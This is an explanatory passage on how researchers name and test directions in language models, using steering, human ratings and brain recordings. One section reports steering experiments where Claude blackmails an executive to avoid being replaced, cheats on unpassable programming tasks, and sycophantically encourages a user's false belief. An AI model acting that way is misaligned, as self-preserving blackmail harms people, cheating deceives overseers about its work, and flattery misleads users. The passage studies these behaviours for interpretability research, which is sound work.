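Emotion names for directions are easy to misread, and they are also among the names most extensively tested against behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story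 from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear. The direction for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average over all emotions. To reduce confounds, the researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

The labels in this procedure come from the model itself. If Claude had an unusual idea of what "nostalgic" means, its stories and the resulting direction would share the mistake. To check for this, the researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions. They also tested the directions on other text, including a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and felt great, in which they varied only the dose. The "terrified" direction was more active at 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000 mg.

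In the first steering test, Claude chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included formatting data into tables and helping someone to defraud elderly people. The researchers converted these preferences into Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players. The more active the "blissful" direction was on an activity, the higher its rating tended to be (r = 0.71). Adding the direction while Claude read an activity raised the rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions that correlated most strongly with preferences also had the largest effects when added (r = 0.85).

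In this case, reading a direction predicted well what steering with it would do, unlike for many directions in *AxBench*. The added vector may have made the activity itself seem more pleasant, much as a more flattering description would, so the result doesn't show that Claude felt bliss.

The researchers then steered Claude in two tests of misconduct. In the first, a blackmail scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. The second test used programming tasks that cannot be passed honestly, to see whether Claude would cheat. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one programming task, with steering that changed activations by 5% of their typical length.

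| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These effects are large and are what the names suggest, but the model's text did not always show the named emotion. When steered towards "desperate" on the programming task, Claude cheated without any visible sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm", though, led to outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

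Other results would have been harder to guess from the directions' names. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, and so did large amounts of "angry". With that much "angry", Claude told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten to reveal. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate would have wrongly concluded that anger made Claude behave better.

"Desperate" also means something narrower here than it would for a person. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words, regardless of whose emotion it is. In conversations, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and neither set was specific to Claude. The researchers looked for a direction that would track a speaker's mood throughout a conversation but did not find a convincing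 one. They also say their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Why many directions cause the same behaviour

Blackmail became more common when the researchers added the "desperate" direction, subtracted "calm", subtracted "nervous" or added a little "angry". We therefore can't tell from a rise in blackmail alone which of these changes a researcher has made.

The arithmetic of a single output explains why. In the toy model, the activation (3, 1) and the weights w = (1, 2) gave some next word a score of 5. Adding (2, 0) raises the score to 7, and so does adding (0, 1), although the two vectors are at right angles. Adding any vector that isn't at right angles to w changes the score. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every vector changes it, though most have only a small effect.

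Liu and colleagues measured how large this problem is in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered with the axis for one pattern of behaviour while testing another, and compared the results with random vectors of the same length. The figures are the difference, in percentage points, between choices with the vector added and choices with it subtracted:

| Vector | Average change in choices |
|---|---|
| Axis for the behaviour under test | 77.9 |
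| Axis for another behaviour, at right angles to the correct one (estimate) | 36.0 |
| Random vector | 9.1 |

Outperforming a random vector is therefore weak evidence that an axis is named correctly. An axis with an unrelated name could easily do the same, and many steering studies make no stricter comparison.

The model sometimes made the same choice but gave different reasons for it. In a scenario about collecting scattered recipes, both the axis for disorganisation and the axis for sensation seeking made the model leave the recipes where they were. With the disorganisation axis, it wrote that gathering them would be more structure than its cooking needed. With the sensation-seeking axis, it described the search as a treasure hunt. In another scenario, an axis for acting rashly in a good mood changed only the model's reason, not its choice.

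Testing several behaviours helps to tell directions apart. Suppose the toy case has a second output with weights (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) raises this score by 2, but adding (0, 1) leaves it unchanged. Similarly, "calm" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, but a name like "calm" also predicts effects on other behaviours. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude more likely to agree with users' unlikely claims, and that subtracting them made it harsher. In one example, adding "loving" made Claude encourage a user's belief that their paintings predicted the future. A name that correctly predicts a pattern of effects has much better support than one that predicts a single change, although two directions could still share the pattern that researchers tested.

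### Comparing directions with people's judgements

Researchers can also check names against human ratings, without steering the model. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most, to 171 emotion directions. The first axis accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%.

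The researchers compared positions on these axes with ratings from a study of people for the 45 emotions on both lists. The first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance each axis has in common with the human ratings, about 66% for valence and 44% for arousal.

Principal component analysis does not name an axis or determine which end is positive, but the ratings provide a basis for doing both. They are much weaker evidence for the 171 separate names. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so swapping the two names would hardly change either correlation, but it would mislead anyone using the directions to monitor the model.

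Judgements of similarity allow a more detailed comparison, because they relate each word to many others. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared people's judgements with the neurons that respond to each concept in three Pythia models. They used the following steps:

1. A language model, Mistral-7B, writes sentences about each concept, such as "cat".
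2. For each neuron, the researchers measure how well its activation separates 400 sentences about cats from 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They use average precision, a score on which perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing would give about 0.29 here.
3. Neurons that score above 0.5 count as experts on that concept.
4. The similarity between two concepts is the number of experts they share, divided by the number that are experts on either:

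J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For instance, if neurons 1 to 4 are expert neurons for cats and neurons 3 to 6 are expert neurons for dogs, the two concepts share two of six neurons, so their similarity is 0.33.

Across 1,000 pairs of words, this measure had a rank correlation with people's similarity ratings of 0.70 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.79 for the largest (12 billion). Agreement between people was 0.84. Comparing the models' activations for single words instead gave correlations of at most 0.25.

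That last comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers used 400 sentences per concept to choose experts but only one isolated word to measure activations. The NeurIPS version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* reports that the neurons also did better than whole-sentence activations, so the extra context probably isn't the full explanation.

The neurons also reflected some of the categories people use. Of the neurons that were experts on "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" in the largest model, 42% were also experts on "animal", compared with baselines of 0.6% and 8%.

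These results support the claim that groups of neurons are arranged somewhat as people arrange concepts, but they are less useful for naming any one neuron. A neuron that is an expert on both "cat" and "dog" could respond to pets, fur or four-legged animals. It could also respond to the word "dog" in sentences about cats, since Mistral-7B may have mentioned the two together. As with the emotion stories, people supplied the judgements used in the final comparison, but a language model wrote the text used to identify the expert neurons.

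A match with human behaviour is more informative when researchers also intervene on the model. To test causal reasoning, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday scenarios and asked them to choose the more likely of two completions. The researchers looked for neurons that predicted people's answers and then disturbed the activity of those neurons. Some carried abstract information about the scenario, and others carried information about its specific content. The content neurons were disproportionately responsible for the models' agreement with people. Without the intervention, the researchers could have credited that agreement to the abstract neurons and named them something like "causal reasoning".

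### Ratings that a model can learn from text

The model can't alter people's ratings. If Claude had swapped the meanings of pleasant and unpleasant emotion words throughout its stories, the directions would have had the wrong names and their correlation with people's valence ratings would have been negative. The same swap could have left a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score unchanged.

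But the ratings are not fully independent evidence, because the text that models learn from is full of people's views about emotions. Writers put "joy" near "celebrate" and "grief" near "funeral", and a model can learn from this that joy is pleasant and grief is not. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by their correlations, and they expect that a simple model of word meanings might show a similar structure if researchers gave it the same stories, or even just the emotion words.

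A comparison with such a model would make the result easier to interpret. Suppose that it reached a correlation of 0.75 with people's valence ratings. Garg's formula for probes would then give Claude's directions a normalised score of

(0.81 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.24

so most of the apparent success would require nothing more than ordinary associations between words. If the simple model reached only 0.3, the score would be 0.73, and the match would say much more about Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they describe the correlations as a sanity check.

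People and models can also make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. Suppose novels and news reports regularly connect loneliness with old age. Readers might judge the two ideas to be more similar than they would from experience alone, and a model trained on the same writing could put their directions close together. The agreement between the readers' judgments and the model's directions would look like independent confirmation, even though both came from the same writing. Asking more people would not reveal the mistake if they had all read similar things.

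Some human behaviour, such as eye movements during reading, does not involve a verbal judgement. Researchers have recorded these movements together with EEG (electrical activity at the scalp). They are harder for a model to learn from what people write than verbal judgements are, although they still depend on the words on the page.

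## What do brain recordings of language carry beyond simple properties of text?

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used brain recordings to interpret language models, whereas most early studies that compared the two used the models to learn about the brain. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a scanner, one word every half second, and the researchers ran the same text through four models. If a layer's activations predicted a brain region's response, they concluded that the layer and the region share information. Earlier experiments on that region then suggest what the information is.

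The first test of the method used a case with a known answer. The word vectors of ELMo, an early language model, carry information about a word's length and part of speech. The vectors and the number of letters predicted some of the same brain activity at the back of the head, starting about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, when the visual system processes it. The vectors and the part of speech predicted some of the same activity at the left front of the head after about 200 milliseconds. These results matched expectations, but length and part of speech are simple properties of the text. Brain recordings can support names that refer to meaning only if the recordings carry information beyond such properties and the models predict that part of the recordings.

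### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. It divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue 2 to 3 mm across that each contain hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) note that the blood response takes 4 to 6 seconds to peak. The scanner typically takes one image every two seconds. At half a second per word, each image covers four words, so researchers can't attribute a response to a single word.

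Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which Andric used to derive directions, records the magnetic field outside the skull up to 1,000 times a second, but it locates the source only to within several centimetres. Electroencephalography (EEG), which some researchers use to train probes for individual people, records voltages at the scalp about as fast as MEG and is also imprecise about location. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed directly on the brain, usually in patients who need surgery for epilepsy. It is fast and precise but covers only part of the brain.

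### Encoding models and noise ceilings

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses from properties of the text or from a language model's activations. For one voxel, the prediction is

ŷ = w·x + b

where x is the activation for the text at that moment, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. An activation often has more entries than the recording has images, so researchers usually use ridge regression, which minimises

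Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the real response and λ sets the penalty for large weights. They fit the weights on one part of the recording and test them on the rest. The score is either the correlation between ŷ and y or R², which has the same form as an NLA's FVE. An R² of 0 means that the model does no better on the test data than always predicting the average of the training data.

Brain recordings contain random noise that even a perfect model could not predict. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could be expected to reach, and researchers estimate it by presenting the same text several times. Suppose a voxel's repeatable response has a variance of 1 across sentences, and each presentation adds noise with a variance of 1. Averaging three presentations reduces the noise variance to 1/3, so the repeatable share of the averaged response's variance is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The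 highest expected correlation is √0.75, or about 0.87. A model with a correlation of 0.43 is at about half the ceiling.

The noise ceiling shows how much of a brain response is repeatable, whether the cause is meaning or something else. For example, a voxel that responds to long sentences will do so every time. A model can therefore reach the ceiling without any information about meaning.

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets and reported that GPT2-XL reached 100% of the ceiling on one dataset. They also found that models that predicted the next word better were better at predicting brain responses. They interpreted this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

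### How a random split exploits slow drift

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 44 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Their first objection is that Schrimpf and colleagues assigned individual moments to the training and test sets at random, so one sentence of a passage could be in the training set and the next in the test set.

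Suppose a person reads four sentences of passage A and then four of passage B, while a slow drift in the scanner raises a voxel's signal from 1 to 8 in equal steps. The regression knows only which passage each sentence belongs to. With a random split, the test set might be sentences 2 and 7. The regression predicts the average of the remaining sentences in each passage, which is 2.67 for A and 6.33 for B. The real values are 2 and 7, so the mean squared error is 0.44. Always predicting the training average of 4.5 has an error of 6.25, so

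R² = 1 − 0.44/6.25 ≈ 0.93

With a split by contiguous blocks, the test set is all of passage B. The regression has no training data from B and can only predict the training average, so R² is 0. The voxel's signal was unrelated to language in both cases.

A language model's activations can work like these passage labels, because sentences from the same passage share a topic and a context. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains only this kind of information. It treats nearby moments as similar and different passages as unrelated. With random splits, the baseline predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained on one dataset, over 50% on another and nearly 100% on the third. With contiguous splits, the baseline's score was necessarily 0, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above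 0.

The split also affected the conclusions. On the dataset of short passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain recordings best with random splits, while the middle layers did so with contiguous splits. With contiguous splits, the link between how well models predicted the next word and how well they predicted brain recordings was no longer significant, unless the comparison included static word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context.

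In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) accepts this criticism of random splits but warns against applying it to the whole field. The three datasets have only 5 to 10 people each, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages. A study of about 100 people that used contiguous splits did find the link with next-word prediction. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They found random splits in only one of 28 studies that used other data. Leakage therefore undermines some influential results, but it doesn't explain why encoding models work in general.

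### Position, word rate and word meaning

Contiguous splits remove the advantage from drift, but a simple property can still predict responses in passages the regression has not seen. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from the position of the text within its passage, sentence or story and from word rate, the number of words in a given time. They calculated how much of a language model's success the baseline accounts for:

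share = 1 − (R² of both − R² of baseline)/(R² of language model)

For example, if the language model explains 4% of the variance, the baseline 3.5% and the two together 4.3%, the language model adds 0.8 percentage points, so the share is 1 − 0.8/4 = 80%. The real shares for GPT2-XL were at least as large:

| Dataset | Baseline | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages (fMRI) | Position, word rate and static word vectors | Over 85% |
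| Isolated sentences (ECoG) | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
| Stories (fMRI) | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

The first row is weaker evidence against meaning than the other two, because static word vectors carry a good deal of meaning, placing "dog" close to "cat", for example. In one of that dataset's two experiments, Feghhi and colleagues found an R² of 0.013 for sentence length and position, 0.025 with word vectors added, and 0.032 for GPT2-XL. Word meaning probably contributed to the increase from adding word vectors, and the surrounding context seems to have added less.

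When word position predicts brain activity, the brain may be responding to position itself or to content that varies with it, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence. Earlier work attributed this rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning, but a regression on word position would also predict it.

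The baseline result is clearer for untrained models. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of how well a GPT2-XL with random weights predicted brain responses. Some researchers had concluded from its surprisingly good predictions that the transformer design is inherently brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues give two reasons why a random network can carry information about position and word rate. They summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences produced larger totals, and GPT2-XL also adds a fixed vector for each position.

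*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter test to MEG and ECoG recordings. Model activations had to predict the recordings better than both a baseline of nuisance properties and the best of eight controls. Some controls were random numbers that changed as smoothly over time as real activations, and others were real activations shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. The activations beat the nuisance baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons but never passed the whole test. Jia also checked whether the method could detect real structure. Repeated recordings from the same brains passed a related test in one dataset, but recordings from different people failed it in another.

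The best of eight controls is hard to beat. Some controls, such as real activations with their layer labels shuffled, keep much of the text's meaning, so a model could score below them and still carry meaning. The result supports the need to check positive scores against strong controls more than it supports the claim that models and brains have nothing in common.

### Which features predict the brain?

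A single score for a whole activation doesn't show which part of it made the prediction. Two groups have therefore replaced activations with sparse autoencoder features, many of which have names.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used 7-tesla fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 200 varied sentences three times. The sentences were separate, had the same number of words and came in a partly random order, so length in words and drift could not easily explain the results. The researchers passed activations from Gemma-2-2B through an SAE with 32,000 features, selected an average of 18 features for each voxel and fitted a regression. The regression always included surprisal, which is −log p averaged over the sentence's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Higher surprisal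 is commonly taken to mean that a sentence is harder to process.

Surprisal alone was enough to predict responses in voxels that earlier work had linked to difficult sentences, and adding SAE features did not significantly improve the predictions. The features did improve predictions for voxels that respond more strongly to either abstract or concrete sentences. Among the brain's language regions, surprisal explained responses in frontal areas fairly well, while the features improved predictions more in temporal areas. Lepori and colleagues found the same broad pattern in two other datasets, one of which recorded people listening to stories. This is good evidence that some brain responses carry information about content that a measure of difficulty doesn't capture.

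However, some of the most useful features had little to do with content. Two of them are active only on the first token of a text. The researchers average each feature over the sentence, so a strength of 6 on that token becomes 1 in a sentence of six tokens and 0.5 in a sentence of twelve. The averages for these two features therefore measure the number of tokens. Since every sentence had the same number of words, a higher token count meant that more of the words were rare ones, which the model splits into pieces. Someone who saw only the score could have mistaken this for a match in meaning.

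The SAE's first features capture the most general information in the activations, and later ones add detail. Brain predictions relied mostly on the first 128 features, 0.4% of the total. This may be partly because a voxel averages over many nerve cells. Whatever the reason, brain data of this kind support a broad name like "scenery" better than a narrow one like "dog parks".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to measure how much of the match between language model and brain comes from meaning. They had GPT-4 sort SAE features from GPT-2 XL into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other categories. They then used these features to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had listened to 27 stories, and tested the predictions on stories left out of training. The table shows the results for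 the best layer.

| Features | Correlation | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic only | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random, with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 | 70% |
| Random, same number as the semantic ones | 0.198 | 65% |
| All except semantic | 0.189 | 62% |

The semantic features are therefore nearly sufficient on their own, reaching 94%. The non-semantic features reach 62% on their own, and the two figures total more than 100% because features of different types overlap heavily. Guo and colleagues attributed 52% of the explained variance to the semantic features alone and found that 28% was shared between types. People's ratings of single words for concreteness, pleasantness, intensity and social content reached a correlation of 0.194, about the same as thousands of random features.

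This comparison doesn't fully answer Hadidi and colleagues, because it divides the variance among types of SAE feature rather than between meaning and properties such as word rate or position. A feature for scenery could also predict position if stories tend to begin by describing a place. The reading-time results are more reassuring, because the semantic features improved predictions of how long people spent on each word even after the researchers controlled for its length, frequency, surprisal and position in the sentence.

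### Other languages and less brain-like models

Translations preserve much of a story's meaning while changing its sounds and grammar. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted responses in all three languages, in largely overlapping brain regions. A match that depended on the sounds or grammar of one language would probably not generalise this well, though the three versions also share the order of events.

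Activations from deeper layers did not consistently predict brain recordings better than static word vectors did, although they explained some variance that the word vectors did not. Yang and colleagues conclude that the match between models and brains mostly reflects stable word meanings rather than similar computations. If so, fMRI can help name a direction that represents a topic, but would be much less useful for a state that depends on context, such as a plan to end a line with "rabbit".

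*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) gives context a larger role. The researchers measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary. It tends to peak in the middle layers, where probes find more abstract information about language. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension usually predicted the brain better, and after the researchers accounted for intrinsic dimension, surprisal did not help explain which layers predicted fMRI best. Yang and colleagues found no such relationship between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction. They averaged the signal over 416 large regions, while Cheng and colleagues analysed individual voxels in three people who each heard about 20 hours of stories. This difference in method could explain the conflicting results.

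Removing the match is another way to find out what it depends on. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. They trained an added component to predict fMRI responses from the activations, and trained the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. For the control models, they shuffled the brain images so that the images no longer matched the text. They then compared the two kinds of model on more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge.

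The less brain-like models did worse overall, especially on syntax and semantics. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was just short of significant on one dataset (p = 0.055) and inconsistent on the other, where the training had also removed less of the match with the brain. These results suggest that the models share more than slow drift with the brain, because losing information about drift should not make a model worse at syntax.

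Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their control doesn't support a claim that strong. Shuffled images give the model nothing consistent to remove, so they are comparing a model that lost some information about the text with one that lost very little. Removing information about word identity without using any brain data might do the same damage. A control that removed an equally predictive set of simple text properties would show whether there was anything special about the information identified using brain data.

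### When models and brains name each other

Lepori and colleagues named SAE feature 79 "scenery" after reading the texts that activate it most, which they found on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. Their claim that certain voxels respond less to scenery depends on that name. The texts include one about losing control and crashing into a ditch and another about a new dog park at an apartment complex, so someone else might have called the feature "accidents" or "neighbourhoods".

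Suppose a researcher names a model feature "accidents" and reports that a brain region responds to accidents. Later, another researcher finds a direction in a different model that predicts the same region, and names it "accidents" because of the brain evidence. The name appears to have support from outside the model, although it originally came from a model's feature. Encoding scores would not reveal the mistake, because they stay the same when features are renamed, even if "calm" and "angry" are swapped.

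Language models already supply some of the names in this kind of research. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify features as semantic, and they acknowledge that this could introduce shared biases. Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer and relabelled 11% of those GPT-4 had called semantic. Correcting for this lowered the correlation only from 0.285 to 0.274, so labelling errors don't explain the main result. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, a language model proposed social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense as themes missing from GPT-2 XL's predictions of brain responses. Training GPT-2 XL on those themes improved its predictions, which supports the proposal but doesn't show that the themes are the best description of what was missing.

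If a brain region is active both when people count objects and when they talk to themselves silently, it doesn't follow that counting involves silent speech. To avoid this mistake, Toneva and Wehbe interpreted a match only when earlier studies had established what the region does in similar tasks, or when a known property of the text, such as word length, explained the same part of the response in the same experiment.

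Guo and colleagues followed the first approach when they used earlier brain research to predict which of five regions should respond to which of five kinds of meaning. They predicted 10 of the 25 possible pairs, such as spatial meaning with the angular gyrus. Seven pairs were significant, and six of these were among the predicted ones, which would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. (The paper's text lists eight pairs, all of them predicted, which doesn't match its count of seven.) The predictions drew on three sources, including a review of 120 brain-imaging studies and a brain map made with word vectors, so they were not completely independent of language statistics.

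Lepori and colleagues found similar support for a group of voxels that they described as responding to people. They searched for more voxels with the same pattern of features, without using location. In the five listeners who had enough of these voxels, 80% of the voxels were in an area that other studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Only 23% of voxels that the features predicted well but in a different pattern were in that area. The location is evidence for the name "people" that doesn't come from the SAE, although the researchers did not test what the area does in these listeners.

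Researchers can also choose the names before using either a model or a brain recording. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) started with 65 properties that earlier researchers had defined, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. Four language models rated how strongly each property applied to a word in its context, so "knife" could be rated more unpleasant in a sentence about an injury than in one about cooking. When a sample of these ratings was compared with judgements from 921 people, the ratings reached 75 to 81% of the noise ceiling. They also predicted fMRI responses better than ratings of the same words without context. People can check whether a word was rated correctly without brain data, so the recordings are needed only to test whether the brain's response varies with the property.

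## How is a direction derived from brain recordings, and how much of it comes from the brain?

Most of the studies so far used brain recordings to test models, features or properties that researchers had already chosen. Andric started from the recordings instead, planning to map how human brains respond to thousands of words, find the map's main axes, and look for matching directions in a language model. Adding these directions changes the words that models write. However, the map stores responses predicted from properties of the text, not the responses recorded for each word, so the recordings influence the directions less than the term "brain-derived" suggests.

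### Measuring which sensors keep in step

*A synchronized multimodal neuroimaging dataset for studying brain language processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes fMRI and MEG recordings of 12 native Mandarin speakers listening to 60 stories of four to seven minutes each. They heard the stories first in the fMRI scanner and again at least a month later during MEG recording, when they answered 92% of the comprehension questions correctly.

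The stories contain 52,269 words, from a vocabulary of 9,153. Wang and colleagues also supplied each word's frequency in a large collection of news, its part of speech, and its vector from a GPT-2 model. All three describe the text and contain nothing from the recordings.

Andric's measure of brain activity is how steadily pairs of sensors keep in step in the theta band, which covers rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second. At each moment, a sensor's rhythm has reached some point in its cycle, which we can write as an angle φ, its phase. The phase-locking value (PLV) of two sensors a and b is

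PLV = |(1/T) Σ exp(i(φₐ(t) − φ_b(t)))|

where the sum runs over T moments. Each term is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase difference, and the PLV is the length of the average arrow. If sensor a is always 30° ahead of sensor b, all the arrows point the same way and the PLV is 1. If the difference is 0° half the time and 90° the other half, the average arrow is (0.5, 0.5) and the PLV is 0.71. If the difference takes the values 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° equally often, the arrows cancel and the PLV is 0.

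Andric calculated these values over two-second windows, with a new window starting every half second. The MEG system has 204 sensors of the type used here, which makes 20,706 pairs. Principal component analysis compressed the values for each window into 128 numbers, which represent the state of the brain during that window.

These states are too coarse to isolate the response to one word. At the speed of these stories, a window covers about five words, and neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data. Several sensors can also pick up the same source in the brain, so a high PLV doesn't necessarily mean that two brain regions are synchronised.

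### From brain states to a word atlas

For each listener, Andric fitted a ridge regression that predicts the 128 numbers from three properties of the text:

- embedding change, a measure of how much a GPT model's representation changes as the text goes on;
- the logarithm of the word's frequency;
- the word's part of speech.

The regression included each property at lags of 0, 0.5 and 1 second, because the brain takes time to respond.

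Andric assigned each window to the word that had started most recently. A word's entry in the atlas is the average of the regression's predictions over all its windows, and then over all 12 listeners. Andric used predictions instead of the recorded states to reduce noise. Words occur fewer than six times on average in the stories, so an average of the recorded states would vary a lot by chance.

Andric then applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the atlas, fixing the number of axes at 20 in advance. ICA finds axes such that the words' positions on one axis are as statistically independent as possible of their positions on the others. As with principal component analysis, the axes come without names, so Andric named them by comparing the words' positions with existing labels and ratings.

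Four of the axes matter most for the later experiments. Andric named axis 15 the frequency axis because it correlates at 0.51 with log frequency, which means frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation along it. Axis 13 separates function words, such as "of" and "because", from content words, such as "river". Axis 19 separates nouns from verbs, and axis 2 separates words for animate things from words for inanimate ones. Andric chose these names before looking at any steering results, so those results could have counted against the names.

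### Finding the axes in a language model

The main target model was TinyLlama, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TinyLlama*, describe as a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 22 layers and activations of 2,048 entries. Andric ran it on the stories and trained an adapter, a second ridge regression that predicts a word's position on each axis from the model's activation h:

f(h) = Wh + b

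On words left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.62 for animacy, 0.50 for nouns and verbs, 0.46 for frequency and 0.24 for function and content words. An adapter for another small model, Qwen2-0.5B, gave similar results. These figures measure how well the model's activations predict the atlas, which itself came from predictions, not how well they predict brain activity.

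Each row of W is a direction in activation space. To steer along axis k, Andric added its row, scaled to a chosen length α, to the activation at every token:

h → h + α W_k/‖W_k‖

Andric generated 256-token texts from 50 prompts, with seven values of α between −5 and 5 and four texts for each. This procedure uses a probe's weights as a displacement. Yao and colleagues warned that this is justified only under a particular measure of length and angle.

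The results are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. A d of 1 means that steering moved the average by one standard deviation. Andric also used perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well, as a rough measure of fluency.

For comparison, Andric built two directions from text alone. The labelled-word contrast is the difference between the means for the 50 most frequent and the 50 least frequent words. The text probe is a linear probe trained to predict log frequency. The table gives the results for layer 11 of TinyLlama.

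| Direction added | Effect on word frequency (d) | Effect on perplexity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-word contrast | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Brain-derived frequency axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | not reported |
| Text probe | −0.30 | 0.45 |

The brain-derived axis clearly made the model use more frequent words without making the text less fluent. But the labelled-word contrast is a better way to get more frequent words, since it raised frequency more and needs only a list of words and their frequencies. The brain-derived axis also lowered perplexity, perhaps partly because common words are easier to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the labelled-word contrast hardly changed perplexity despite its larger effect on frequency.

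Andric gives more weight to the comparison with the text probe, which moved word frequency in the wrong direction and made the text less fluent. This failure is less surprising given *AxBench*, where probes also steered much worse than differences of means. The probe's failure shows that one text-based direction steers badly, but another in the table steers better than the brain-derived axis.

### The same axes in other models

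Steering along the function/content axis had a statistically significant effect in all three models that Andric steered, with an absolute d of 0.21 in TinyLlama, 0.44 in Qwen2-0.5B and 0.30 in GPT-2. The noun/verb axis also had significant effects, of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.14 respectively. These figures are changes in the adapter's score, which is weak evidence because the steering vector comes from the same adapter. Stronger evidence is that steering along the function/content axis changed the ratio of function to content words in the text itself. With perplexity held equal, that effect was 0.61 in TinyLlama and 1.06 in Qwen2-0.5B.

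The frequency axis worked in TinyLlama and Qwen2-0.5B but had no detectable effect in GPT-2 (d = −0.03, p = 0.57). In TinyLlama, its effect on the adapter's score also depended on the layer, at −0.85 in layer 4, 0.55 in layer 11 and 0.26 in layer 20. Andric treats the layer-4 results as secondary because the effects there were inconsistent between prompts.

Language may partly explain the GPT-2 result, because the atlas contains Chinese words and GPT-2 learned from text that was almost entirely English. TinyLlama also learned mainly from English text and code. Zhang and colleagues tested its first version on Chinese and found an accuracy of 33.7% on a three-option task and 54.5% on choosing between two story endings, both close to guessing. It did better on a pronoun test, at 68.5%.

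A model trained on so little Chinese may still encode simple properties of Chinese words, such as how common they are. TinyLlama's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so it probably splits rare Chinese characters into several pieces, and the adapter could use this splitting to estimate frequency. Repeating the experiment with a model trained mainly on Chinese would show whether the weaker axes, such as animacy, depend on training on more Chinese.

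### A weak check with fMRI

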